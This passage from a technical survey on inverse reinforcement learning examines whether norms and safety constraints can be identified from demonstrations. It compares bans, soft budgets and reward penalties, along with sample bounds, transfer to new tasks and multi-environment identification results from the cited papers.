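Knowing the task reward doesn't guarantee that the constraint is identifiable, though work on constraint inference sometimes presents it that way. In the example with three routes, suppose an exactly optimal driver always takes B, and the norm is a list of banned routes. The list must include A, because A has a higher task reward than B, and it can't include B. It may or may not include C, which the driver would avoid anyway. If n routes are worse than B, then 2ⁿ different lists are consistent with the same trips.

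This is still less ambiguous than a penalty on A, which could be any number from 3 upwards, because a ban has no size to estimate. But the observer gets this advantage by assuming that the norm is a ban, and the trips would look the same if the driver were merely willing to spend up to four extra minutes to avoid A.

The usual way to choose among the lists is to prefer the shortest. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the demonstrator takes each allowed trip with probability proportional to exp(βR_T) and never takes a forbidden one. A ban redistributes the probability of the trips it removes among the rest, so the most likely constraint is the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated trip. With β = 1 and no bans, the driver would take B on 4.7% of trips. Banning A raises this to 99.9%,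 and banning C as well raises it to 100%.

An unrestricted search would accept even the tiny improvement from banning C. As Scobee and Sastry point out, it would always end by forbidding every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. They suggest choosing from a library of plausible constraints, penalising long lists of constraints, or adding one ban at a time until the improvement falls below a threshold. They use the last method, and measure improvement by the fall in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed trips and the predicted ones. For a driver who only takes B, banning A reduces the divergence by 3.05 and banning C reduces it by 0.0009. With their threshold of 0.1, the search would ban A but not C.

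Given the known reward, the absence of A is surprising but the absence of C is not. Reaching a single answer still requires a preference for few bans, which can miss real norms. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. With 100 demonstrations, it missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent with that goal would almost never make the move anyway. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations produced more false bans.

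They also tested the method on people. They first learned a distance-based reward from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method found the obstacle but missed some of the cells it covered and wrongly marked three cells outside it. The walks through the empty space are a good source for R_T because they show how people pursue the task without the constraint.

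A short list can also put the ban in the wrong place. In the earlier grid of two columns and five rows, the third cell of the direct path is forbidden. Suppose trips can last at most six moves and the observer sees one trip. It leaves the left column after the second cell and returns only in the goal's row. A ban on the third cell leaves four possible trips, while a ban on the fourth leaves three. The observed trip has a probability of 1/4 under the true ban and 1/3 under the false one, so the method picks the false one. At a threshold of 0.1, it continues until it has banned every cell that the trip missed. Further trips correct the mistake if some of them pass through the fourth cell, but not if the agent always takes the same detour.

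The method also requires that no demonstration violate the constraint, so it rules out a ban on A for a driver who takes A on 11.9% of trips, however reluctantly. And a constraint need not be a norm. In Scobee and Sastry's car example, the speed limit and the engine's maximum acceleration are both constraints, and the method treats them alike.

### The feasible cost set

Instead of choosing one constraint, an observer can describe all the cost functions that fit. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions for this feasible cost set. Let A_c be an action's advantage measured in cost instead of reward, so that a positive value means the action costs more than the demonstrator's policy. Then

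A_c(s, a) = 0 for each action the demonstrator takes,

A_c(s, a) > 0 for each untaken action with A_T(s, a) > 0,

A_c(s, a) ≤ 0 for each untaken action with A_T(s, a) ≤ 0.

Route A has a positive task advantage, so the condition for such actions applies to it. An optimal demonstrator would have taken route A if it broke no constraint, so route A must break one.

The condition for the remaining untaken actions, including route C, comes instead from Yue, Li and Liu's definition of the feasible cost set, which includes only cost functions with as few violating state-action pairs as possible. If the driver's norm bans C as well as A, the true cost function isn't in that set. The feasible set of reward corrections has no such rule and keeps every residual that fits.

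In their informal discussion, Yue, Li and Liu treat an untaken path as forbidden if it is exactly as good for the task as the demonstrator's path. They don't make this inference in their formal conditions, which is safer because an exactly optimal driver may have picked one of two equally good routes.

The cost functions that meet these conditions have the form

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a)A_T(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

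where ζ is non-negative and V is the demonstrator's own expected cost from each state. Under a hard constraint V is zero, and a positive cost can appear only where the task advantage is positive. Its size doesn't matter, because any positive cost exceeds a budget of zero. Under a soft constraint the size does matter, and the conditions hold only if the demonstrator takes one action in each state.

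Yue, Li and Liu prove that under a soft constraint, a demonstrator who passes over an action with a positive task advantage must already be using the whole budget. Otherwise the demonstrator could take the better action occasionally and earn more task reward. Suppose A has a cost of 1 per trip, B has no cost and the budget is 0.12. An optimal driver then takes A on 12% of trips. An optimal driver who never takes A must have a budget of zero.

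### A limit or a price

Most algorithms for constraint inference use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the penalty per unit of cost. With the right λ, an agent that maximises R_T − λc with no constraint does as well as one that maximises R_T within the budget. These algorithms have to find the cost function, λ and the best policy together, which makes three nested optimisation problems.

*Simplifying constraint inference with inverse reinforcement learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proposed merging the cost function c and its multiplier λ into a single term, λc. This leaves two nested problems, and the unknown term becomes a reward correction, −λc. According to Yue and colleagues, the simplification did not make constraint learning worse in the paper's experiments.

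But the multiplier λ depends on the task, so the merged term does too. For the driver who may take A on at most 12% of trips, λ is 3 because each additional trip along A would save 3 minutes. If A's task advantage rises to 6 minutes, λ rises to 6 and the driver still takes A on 12% of trips, but a correction learned from the original task stays at −3.

| Task advantage of A over B | Price λ under the limit | Share of A: limit of 12%, exactly optimal | Share of A: penalty of 3, exactly optimal | Share of A: penalty of 5, soft-optimal, β = 1 |
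|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 3 (observed) | 3 | 12% | Any share | 11.9% |
| 6 | 6 | 12% | 100% | 73.1% |

All three drivers can produce nearly the same trips on the observed task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, for soft-optimal demonstrators, the constrained problem has exactly the same solution as an unconstrained problem with the reward R_T − λc, provided some policy stays strictly within the constraint's limit. So we can't tell from trips on one task whether such a demonstrator is obeying a limit or maximizing a reward that includes a penalty.

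### How much data each form needs

Yue and colleagues compare upper bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate the two feasible sets. Both assume that the observer can ask, for any state and action, where the action leads and what the demonstrator would do there. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds are

4γ²R_max²|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴κ²) for reward corrections,

γ²σ²|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁶κ²) for cost functions.

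Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and κ is the target error. The bound for cost functions is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The constant σ makes the difference larger still when some task advantage is close to zero.

The additional samples are used to estimate task advantages. Under the conditions, an untaken action is labeled a violation if its advantage is slightly positive but not if it is slightly negative, so a small error in the estimated dynamics can reverse the label. The same error would only slightly change −A_T, the corresponding limit on a reward correction.

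However, both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that constraints require more data. They also measure errors in different quantities, since κ refers to rewards in one bound and costs in the other.

### Transfer to a new task

The main argument for learning a constraint is that it may keep a robot safe when the task changes. Yue and colleagues return to their example of two paths worth 2 and 1, where a correction of −1 − η on an unsafe state makes the first path worth less than the second. If the paths are worth 2 + η and 1 − η in a new environment, the old correction leaves the unsafe path worth 1, which is more than 1 − η. The robot therefore takes the unsafe path, whereas a ban on the unsafe state would still prevent this.

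They also give figures for the small grid with γ = 0.7, where a penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell makes the detour worth 2.401 and the direct path worth 1.9. In the new environment, the goal's reward doubles from 10 to 20, and movement becomes partly random in four cells. The direct path is then worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046, so the robot drives through the forbidden cell. It would do so even without the randomness, because the detour would be worth only 20 × 0.7⁴ = 4.802. In that case, the penalty of 3 fails once the goal is worth more than about 12.

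Their theorem generalises this. It divides the change in an action's Q-value into the effects of the new reward, the new dynamics and the new policy. A correction becomes unsafe if, in some state, these effects together favour a violating action over each alternative by more than the violating action's original disadvantage against that alternative. In the grid, the direct path's original disadvantage was 0.501. It gained 4.9 and the detour gained 1.645, a difference of 3.255.

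The theorem allows some feasible corrections to succeed. A penalty of 1,000 on the forbidden cell would also have explained the original detour, and it would still have kept the agent off the cell when the reward was doubled. But the demonstrations give no reason to prefer it to a penalty of 3. Treating the norm as a hard constraint selects the most severe interpretation, which would be a mistake if the norm were a matter of degree.

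For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred cost function prevents violations at state-action pairs that would both have beaten the demonstrator's behaviour on the old task and beat safe behaviour on the new one. The inferred cost is positive at all of these pairs, and no reward can compensate for it when the budget is zero. The guarantee doesn't cover other pairs. If the new task rewards are (0, 0, 5), route C becomes attractive for the first time. The inferred constraint doesn't ban C even if the driver's norm does, because the rule of fewest bans left C out.

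Soft constraints have a weaker guarantee. Changes in the task reward alone don't affect the cost of a given policy, but changes in dynamics do. Suppose the true cost of entering the forbidden cell is 1, and the budget, adjusted for the delay before the agent gets there, is 0.8. An inferred cost of 0.85 also exceeds the budget, so it explains the detour. Now suppose the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The expected cost under the inferred function is then 0.765, which is within the budget, although the true expected cost of 0.9 still exceeds it.

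### What the experiments found

Yue and colleagues tested both methods on four 7-by-7 grids, using three random seeds for each test. Entering a forbidden cell had a cost of 1. In the original environments, the goal had a reward of 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the new environments, the goal had a reward of 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time. Reward corrections converged faster in the original environments, as expected from the sample bounds, but led to violations in the new ones. The policies based on inferred costs reached a cost of about zero in the new environments and earned about as much reward as the expert.

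These tests put corrections at a disadvantage, because a goal reward multiplied by up to 15 easily outweighs a small penalty. A test with a soft constraint and a budget of 0.015 is more informative because it changed the reward gradually.

| Goal's reward in the new environment | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
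| Inferred cost function | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Another experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind it. The new environment multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction again learned faster at first but failed to prevent violations after the change, while the cost function transferred better. Since the rewards and observations changed together, this test doesn't show which change caused the failure.

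Safety is an incomplete test, because a robot that only repeats demonstrated actions is safe. Yue and colleagues therefore bound how much a soft-optimal robot loses by using an inferred hard constraint under new dynamics. The bound is small if the dynamics are similar and the constraint performs almost perfectly with the new reward under the old dynamics. The bound also assumes that every policy regularly visits every permitted state. In practice it is very loose. With four actions and γ = 0.9, it multiplies the loss under the old dynamics by a constant that includes a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million.

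### Active constraints hide rewards

A constraint can also make the reward harder to identify. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to their example of a soft-optimal agent (β = 1) that chooses an action worth 2 over one worth 0 88% of the time. When they add a rule that the agent may take the better action at most 75% of the time, it takes that action exactly 75% of the time. The constraint is active, meaning the agent has used the whole budget.

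The cap limits how strong a preference the agent can show, so an observer can conclude only that the reward difference is at least log 3, or about 1.1. An observer who ignored the cap would infer a difference of exactly log 3.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that active constraints add ambiguity beyond potential shaping. If a reward fits a soft-optimal demonstrator's behavior, so does the sum of that reward, a shaping term, and any non-negative multiple of each active constraint's cost function.

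In this example the constraint is known and the reward is unknown, the reverse of constraint inference. But the example is relevant to the normative residual whenever a known rule operates alongside an unknown norm. Suppose a permit allows each car to use the residential street on at most 11.9% of trips, and a soft-optimal driver with β = 1 uses the full allowance. An observer who didn't know about the permit would infer a normative penalty of 5 on A, but one who knew about it would conclude only that the penalty is at most 5. The penalty could be zero, because the permit alone could explain the driver's restraint.

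Leaving out a known constraint can distort the learned reward badly. In an experiment by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an expert moved around a 36-cell grid under two constraints, each with a threshold of 0.02. They learned the expert's reward, removed the constraints and compared the resulting occupancy with the expert's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The error was 0.24 or more when they ignored the constraints during learning. It was 0.021 when they included the constraints and allowed a reward in every cell, and about 0.0000001 when they also restricted rewards to boundary cells. That restriction worked because no reward confined to those cells could match a combination of shaping and constraint costs.

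### Forbidden states and states of no return

Suppose a one-way street leads only into the quiet zone. A driver who refuses to enter the zone must also avoid the street. A ban on the zone, a ban on the street and a ban on both all produce the same trips.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that this problem affects constraint inference generally. They distinguish the failure set, which contains the states where a violation has happened, from the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The tube includes the failure set and, in this example, the street. An agent that avoids the tube also avoids failure, and an agent that always avoids failure can never enter the tube, since it would have no way out. The two rules therefore have the same best policies, and safe demonstrations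 can't distinguish them.

They also prove that an idealised learning algorithm recovers the tube. The algorithm scores each state by the logarithm of how often an unconstrained learner visits it divided by how often the expert does. The score is infinite where the expert never goes. If the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

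That condition on the expert is hard to meet. If the expert never visits a safe place because it has no reason to go there, the algorithm gives that place an infinite score too. The result is larger than the tube and includes the same kind of false ban that the rule of fewest bans was meant to prevent. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee, and they use demonstrations from many tasks to improve it.

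Their experiments used a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle despite disturbances such as wind. One version of the car could change speed and direction quickly, and the other responded more slowly. They collected demonstrations for about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, learned a constraint for each version, and calculated the true tubes separately. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, although limited coverage caused some errors. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that constraint inference has appeared to recover the failure set because researchers often use agile systems.

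The difference matters when the dynamics change. At 50 km/h, a lorry that brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, while a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14. The norm against hitting things is the same for both vehicles, but a constraint learned from the lorry also depends on the lorry's stopping distance. It forbids travelling at 50 km/h within about 28 metres of a stationary obstacle, so a car that follows it brakes earlier than necessary.

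Qadri and colleagues use how the tubes fit inside one another to work out how well a learned constraint transfers between systems. A constraint learned from a very agile system transfers well to a less agile one because it is close to the failure set, but one learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one too cautious. Even a moderately agile system's constraint can make a sluggish one too cautious, because the sluggish system has to start avoiding a region that already includes a safety margin.

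### When each form suits a norm

A hard constraint suits a prohibition that the agent can be certain of obeying, such as a rule against entering a restricted area. It remains effective however much the task reward grows. But if outcomes are random, a violation budget of zero rules out every policy with any chance of a violation. A hard constraint against injuring anyone would therefore rule out driving. For such norms, either the constraint has to apply to something the agent controls, such as knowingly driving into a crowd, or the budget has to be positive.

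A soft constraint suits a quota, such as a limit on noise or on the share of trips through a residential street. It is a poor substitute for a prohibition, partly because of discounting. As Yue and colleagues point out, any violation fits within a positive budget if it happens late enough. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 0.01 and a cost of 1 per violation, an agent with no earlier violations can commit one after 44 steps and stay within budget.

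A reward penalty suits norms that people weigh against other things. A driver who normally avoids a residential street may use it to get someone to hospital, and a robot with a penalty can learn to do the same, while a robot with a ban can't. But a penalty also lets a robot drive through a forbidden cell when the goal is worth 20 instead of 10. An observer who has seen only one task must use other knowledge of the norm to decide whether wrongly allowing exceptions would be worse than wrongly refusing them.

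## How many tasks or environments would identify the norm?

An observer who watches the same person in several situations can rule out residual rewards that would remain possible after watching only one. The number of situations needed depends mainly on who chooses them and on whether the norm may depend on actions as well as states.

### Norms that agree on every task

Amin and colleagues call two norms behaviourally equivalent if, for every environment and task reward, adding either norm to the task reward gives the same optimal policies. An observer doesn't need to tell equivalent norms apart, because a robot would behave identically with either. As explained earlier, two state-only norms are equivalent only when they differ by a constant.

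Tasks can therefore reveal a norm's strength. Suppose a driver can wait in a lay-by or a car park. The free constant lets us set the car park's normative reward to zero. One candidate norm gives the lay-by 0.3 per step and another gives it 0.6. Without task rewards, a driver with either norm waits in the lay-by. If the task reward is −0.45 per step in the lay-by and zero in the car park, the lay-by's total is −0.15 under the first norm and 0.15 under the second, so only a driver with the stronger norm waits there.

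Amin and Singh studied an earlier version of the problem, in which the learner changes the environment but adds no task reward. Their learner can't distinguish a normative reward of 0.3 from one of 0.6, so it recovers the norm only up to a positive multiple and a constant. Cao and colleagues attribute this limit to both papers, but when a known task reward varies, only the constant remains unknown.

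### When the learner designs the tasks

Amin and colleagues show that a learner who may design every task can find a state-only norm by binary search. They use a single environment in which the demonstrator can, in each state, stay put or move to a reference state with a total reward of zero and no way out. An exactly optimal demonstrator stays if the state's total reward is positive and moves if it is negative. The learner adjusts the task reward based on the choice and repeats the test.

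Suppose normative rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the lay-by's true value is 0.3. In each task, the learner sets the task reward to minus the midpoint of the values still possible.

| Task | Task reward for the lay-by | Total reward | Choice | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Move | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
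| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | Move | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | −0.0125 | Move | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | −0.2813 | 0.0188 | Stay | 0.2813 to 0.3125 |
| 7 | −0.2969 | 0.0031 | Stay | 0.2969 to 0.3125 |

After k tasks, the midpoint of the remaining interval is within 1/2^k of the true value. Seven tasks therefore guarantee an error of at most 1/128, which is less than 0.01. The final midpoint here is 0.305.

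The learner can search all the states at once by setting a different task reward for each state. It then needs on the order of log(1/ε) tasks to reach an accuracy of ε, however many states there are, but the number of choices it must observe still grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states besides the reference state, seven tasks require 7,000 choices.

In the seventh task, staying is better by only 0.003 per step, and a real driver might not notice. Such mistakes cause only limited error in the estimate. If the driver wrongly left the lay-by in the third task, where staying was better by 0.05, the learner would discard every value above 0.25. All later choices would then push the estimate up towards 0.25, leaving a final error of about 0.05, the same as the difference the driver overlooked.

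A norm that depends on actions causes a more serious error. Suppose the driver also incurs a one-off normative penalty of 1 for pulling out of the lay-by, and γ = 0.9. Staying for ever avoids this penalty, which is equivalent to 0.1 per step, so the search settles near 0.4 instead of 0.3. Testing more task rewards wouldn't expose the mistake, because they can't reveal potential shaping.

In effect, the search finds how much task reward it would take for the driver to give up the lay-by. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that economists use similar techniques to elicit people's utilities through questions, but their own learner relies on behaviour alone.

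### When the tasks simply arrive

A household robot can rarely design its own tasks, so Amin and colleagues also let tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. As in the earlier protocol, a person objects when the robot's policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε. Each objection counts as a mistake, and the person then demonstrates the best policy.

The robot isn't guaranteed to identify the norm under these rules. If the same task arrives every day, one demonstration is enough for the robot to imitate the demonstrated behavior, and later days add no information. Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of mistakes.

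Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible norms that always contains the true one. The number of dimensions, d, is the number of states other than the reference state. The robot plans as if the ellipsoid's centre, c, were the norm. When the person objects, let x be the occupancy of the robot's policy and x* the occupancy of the demonstration. Multiplying a reward by an occupancy state by state and adding up the results gives the policy's average reward per step, so

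(R_T + R_N)·(x* − x) > ε, because the person objected, and

(R_T + c)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the robot's policy was the best one for c.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the task reward and leaves (R_N − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The true norm therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The robot discards the half on the other side, finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the rest, and moves its estimate to the new centre.

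In one dimension, the ellipsoid is an interval and each mistake halves it, as in the binary search. In more dimensions, the new ellipsoid bulges beyond the half it encloses, so progress is slower. Each mistake is certain to reduce the volume only by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which is a reduction of about 4.4% when d = 10. The algorithm never discards a norm within ε/2 of the true one in every state, so the ellipsoid can't shrink for ever. Comparing its first and last possible volumes gives at most

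2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is of order d² log(d/ε). With d = 10 and a tolerance of 0.01 per step, the limit is about 1,570.

In the worst case, any algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. To prove this, Amin and colleagues describe an adversary who asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that the norm is equally likely to favour either answer. The robot is wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range of values for only one state. A learner who designs the tasks can test every state at once, so the number of states matters here but not in the binary search. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the proof gives about 12 unavoidable mistakes. The gap between 12 and 1,570 is too wide for an engineer to learn much from these results about how often the person would have to step in.

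People usually demonstrate single trips, not occupancies, and a single trip depends partly on chance. Amin and colleagues adapt the algorithm by averaging a batch of corrections before each cut. The limit on mistakes then also grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε roughly quadruples the limit. A norm built from a few features, such as noise and distance from pedestrians, needs fewer corrections. After the tolerance is rescaled, the number of features replaces d, so the limit no longer depends on the number of states.

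### Why few mistakes don't imply identification

A robot may make few mistakes because it has learned the norm or because its tasks haven't required it to know the norm. Suppose a delivery robot has so far delivered to only nine of a city's ten districts. It may go years without an objection and still have learned nothing about norms in the tenth. The limit on mistakes doesn't determine when the remaining ones will occur. It doesn't limit how serious they will be either, because an objection to a slightly inconsiderate policy counts the same as an objection to a dangerous one.

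Amin and colleagues prove that the norm is identified to within ε in every state once the robot can no longer make a mistake on any task, however it breaks ties between equally good policies. But the robot can't confirm this from a run of successes, because it doesn't control which tasks arrive, so the person must keep checking its policies. Amin and colleagues treat identification as the point at which this supervision can end.

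### Changing the task reward in a fixed environment

In many settings, the learner can change the task reward but not the environment. A taxi firm, for example, can change its fares but not the streets. Whether changing the reward is enough to identify the norm depends on how much the driver's decisions alter the share of time spent in each state.

Amin and colleagues measure this with a diversity score called the spread. They write the occupancies of K policies as the columns of a matrix and subtract the average column from each. The spread is the smallest of the matrix's d singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in different directions. If it is positive, a suitable sequence of tasks, of order d² log(d/ε), brings the estimate within

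ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread

of the true norm in every state. K can be astronomically large if it includes every policy, but the formula also holds for a smaller selection, so the learner can use a few policies that differ greatly.

Suppose the only states are a quiet zone and the streets outside. If one policy spends all its time in the zone and another spends none, the spread is about 0.71 and the formula gives an accuracy of ε. If the driver can only vary the share of time in the zone between 50% and 60%, the spread is about 0.07 and the error can be ten times larger. With a tolerance of 0.01, the robot could then misjudge the zone's normative reward by 0.1 without anyone objecting, because the mistake would reduce the reward by at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per step.

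To find such errors, the proof sets the task reward to minus the current estimate of the norm. The robot then regards all policies as equally good, but if the estimate is wrong, the person prefers some to others. The theorem assumes that the robot breaks the tie in favour of a policy the person objects to, because it would learn nothing from the task if it happened to choose a good one.

If the norm may also depend on actions, the spread over state-action pairs is always zero, because no set of policies varies in the direction of potential shaping.

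### Two environments or two discount factors

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more than an exactly optimal one, so far fewer situations can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that two situations can identify, up to a constant, a norm that depends on states and actions, if β is known and the situations differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors.

Their theorem concerns total rewards, but a known task reward is easy to include. As in the two-task method for finding β, the observer equates two versions of the formula for residuals. With everything unknown on the left, this gives

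V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = (1/β)[log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)] + R_T1(s, a) − R_T2(s, a).

Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over next states under each set of dynamics. The task rewards appear only on the right, among the known quantities. If both demonstrators have the same task, they cancel. If one is delivering parcels and the other is commuting, the observer subtracts each one's own task reward. The unknowns have the same coefficients either way, so the task rewards don't affect whether the equations have a unique solution. Once the observer has V₁, the formula for residuals gives the norm.

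Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test a computer can run. The coefficients on the left form a matrix with a row for every state-action pair and two columns for every state. The norm is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one less than the number of columns because adding a constant to the norm raises V₁ and V₂ without affecting behaviour. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations and 200 unknowns, and the matrix must have rank 199. The 201 surplus equations then provide a check, because the system will usually have no solution if the two demonstrators have different norms.

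A second discount factor helps in the quiet-zone example. As before, e is the charge for entering, m is the charge for each step of staying, and x is the charge for leaving. A driver's choices determine only e + γx and m − (1 − γ)x.

| Norm | e + γx at γ = 0.9 | m − (1 − γ)x at γ = 0.9 | e + γx at γ = 0.5 | m − (1 − γ)x at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry charge of 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 for staying, 10 for leaving | 9 | 0 | 5 | −4 |

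If e + γx is 9 for the patient driver and 5 for the impatient one, then 0.4x = 4, so x = 10, e = 0 and m = 1.

The two discount factors should be far apart. An error of 0.1 in one value of e + γx changes the estimate of x by 0.25 when the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 5 when they are 0.9 and 0.88. More generally, Cao and colleagues warn that the result is stable only if the matrix's largest singular value isn't too many times its second smallest. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the estimated matrix pass the rank test when the true one fails. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value to exceed a margin, which is about 0.025 with four actions, γ = 0.9 and transition matrices accurate to 0.01.

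Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed the test. They also recovered the reward on a 100-cell grid, either by changing how often the agent moved at random or by changing only the discount factor. Random environments are an easy case, though, because generating them at random almost ensures that their actions have varied effects.

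Two discount factors don't always suffice. If the dynamics stay the same, Rolland and colleagues show that this method works exactly when a single demonstrator's behaviour would identify a state-only norm. The four-state version of the quiet zone, which records whether a car has just entered or just left, fails that condition. For example, a driver might receive a normative reward of 0.45 for entering, pay 1.4 for leaving on the next step, and receive 1 on the step after that. The discounted total for the visit is

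0.45 − 1.4γ + γ²,

which is zero at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. One can choose rewards for the other steps so that longer visits also total zero. Neither driver's behaviour would reveal this peculiar norm. A third driver with γ = 0.7 would reveal it, because the total would then be −0.04. Rolland and colleagues extend the rank test to three demonstrators, who together must give a rank of 3|S| − 1.

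### Transfer to a new environment

Some parts of a norm remain hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward cannot be identified up to a constant if the state includes an exogenous variable, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, as the weather does. Like the earlier dislike of litter, a driver's dislike of rain has no effect on behaviour, though a norm of slowing down in the rain can still affect it.

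A robot may not need to identify the norm fully to behave correctly. Rolland and colleagues show that every norm that fits two demonstrators also produces the right behaviour in a third environment exactly when a demonstrator in that environment would add no information about the norm. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. Four demonstrators under different wind conditions did not identify the reward, but they provided enough information to predict the best policy under any other wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

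They also studied a standard model of a firm's investment, in which productivity is exogenous. The model had 400 states, so the rank needed to be 799, but two environments gave only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments identified the reward exactly, including the constant. If the firm's profit is known, the observer could make such an assumption about the residual alone. But the assumption might be wrong. If the firm also cared about something unlisted, such as pollution, that concern would have to appear in the weights of the listed features.

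A reward must be identified more precisely to transfer to new dynamics in general than to transfer to one particular new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider every small change in the dynamics together with every possible limit on known constraint costs. For soft-optimal demonstrators, they prove that all the rewards that fit the demonstrations transfer to these new conditions if and only if those rewards differ only by a constant. They prove this by finding two sets of dynamics, arbitrarily close to the original, that together reveal any other difference. If the reward is unrestricted, demonstrations in one environment never guarantee this transfer, because shaping leaves one free number for every state instead of a single constant.

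The theorem doesn't measure how much a failure to transfer matters. In the earlier example of a lane beside the quiet zone, two state-action norms both imposed an expected charge of 4.5 for taking the lane when half of all cars ended up in the zone. If the share falls to 45%, the expected charge stays at 4.5 under one norm and drops to 4.05 under the other. Transfer has failed in the theorem's sense, but few drivers would change their route.

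Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of suitable features can restore the guarantee. In their grid experiment, restricting the reward to boundary cells did so. When R_T is known, only the residual has to satisfy the restriction, so the task reward can take any form.

### Could people supply the data?

The results make different demands on the demonstrator and the observer.

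| Result | Norm may depend on | Demonstrator | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search (Amin and colleagues) | States | Exactly optimal | A choice in every state for each designed task |
| Ellipsoid algorithm (Amin and colleagues) | States | Exactly optimal | Objections and corrections on tasks that arrive |
| Fixed environment (Amin and colleagues) | States | Exactly optimal | Objections and corrections on designed task rewards |
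| Designed environments (Amin and Singh) | States | Exactly optimal | Policies or trips in each environment |
| Rank condition (Rolland and colleagues) | States and actions | Soft-optimal, known β | All choice probabilities in two or more situations |
| Transfer to nearby dynamics (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | States and actions | Soft-optimal or similar | One complete policy and a restriction on the reward |

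None of these results covers a norm that may depend freely on whole transitions. The observer would need to vary both the discount factor and the dynamics to identify such a norm in a random environment, because neither change alone removes both ambiguities described earlier.

People could do something like the binary search in a driving simulator, where an experimenter pays them a set amount per minute to wait in each place. This would work only if the payment acted as the task reward in the intended units and the driver's norm stayed the same when money was at stake. Objecting to a robot's plans is closer to what people already do, but judging whether a plan is within a small tolerance of the best alternative is much harder than noticing that it is rude.

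Changing the environment is often practical. Amin and Singh suggest asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain, or watching a mouse in several mazes. When the learner can use only a limited set of environments, they propose choosing at each step the one likely to reveal the most about the reward. They prove that this rule matches the best plan up to logarithmic factors.

Different discount factors are harder to arrange. An observer could compare a patient person with an impatient one, but their norms might differ too. It may be easier to end trips at random. If a driver has γ = 0.9 and each step has a 4/9 chance of being the last, the driver discounts the future as if γ were 0.5. As with a fixed deadline, this works only if no charges can fall due after the trip ends.

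The rank condition also requires many repeated observations. With 100 states and four actions, the observer must estimate 400 choice probabilities in each situation, including those of actions that the person almost never takes. Rolland and colleagues concede that people don't follow the soft-optimal model. They say their results extend to other strongly convex bonuses for varied behaviour, but leave open whether these describe people better. Extending the results can't remove the ambiguity that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found under the squared-probability bonus, where the demonstrator never takes some actions.

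Rolland and colleagues also suggest watching one demonstrator as the environment changes, an approach they consider especially relevant to economics and finance. This avoids assuming that two people share a norm, but the demonstrator must keep the same norm throughout. Each version of the environment must also last long enough for the demonstrator to adapt and for the observer to estimate the new choice probabilities.

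## Do learning algorithms recover the norm in practice?

The theory for several tasks assumes an observer who can solve the relevant equations exactly. In practice, a program has to estimate the residual reward from recorded trajectories, usually with a neural network, and its estimate can be wrong even when the data determine the correct one.

### From one task to several

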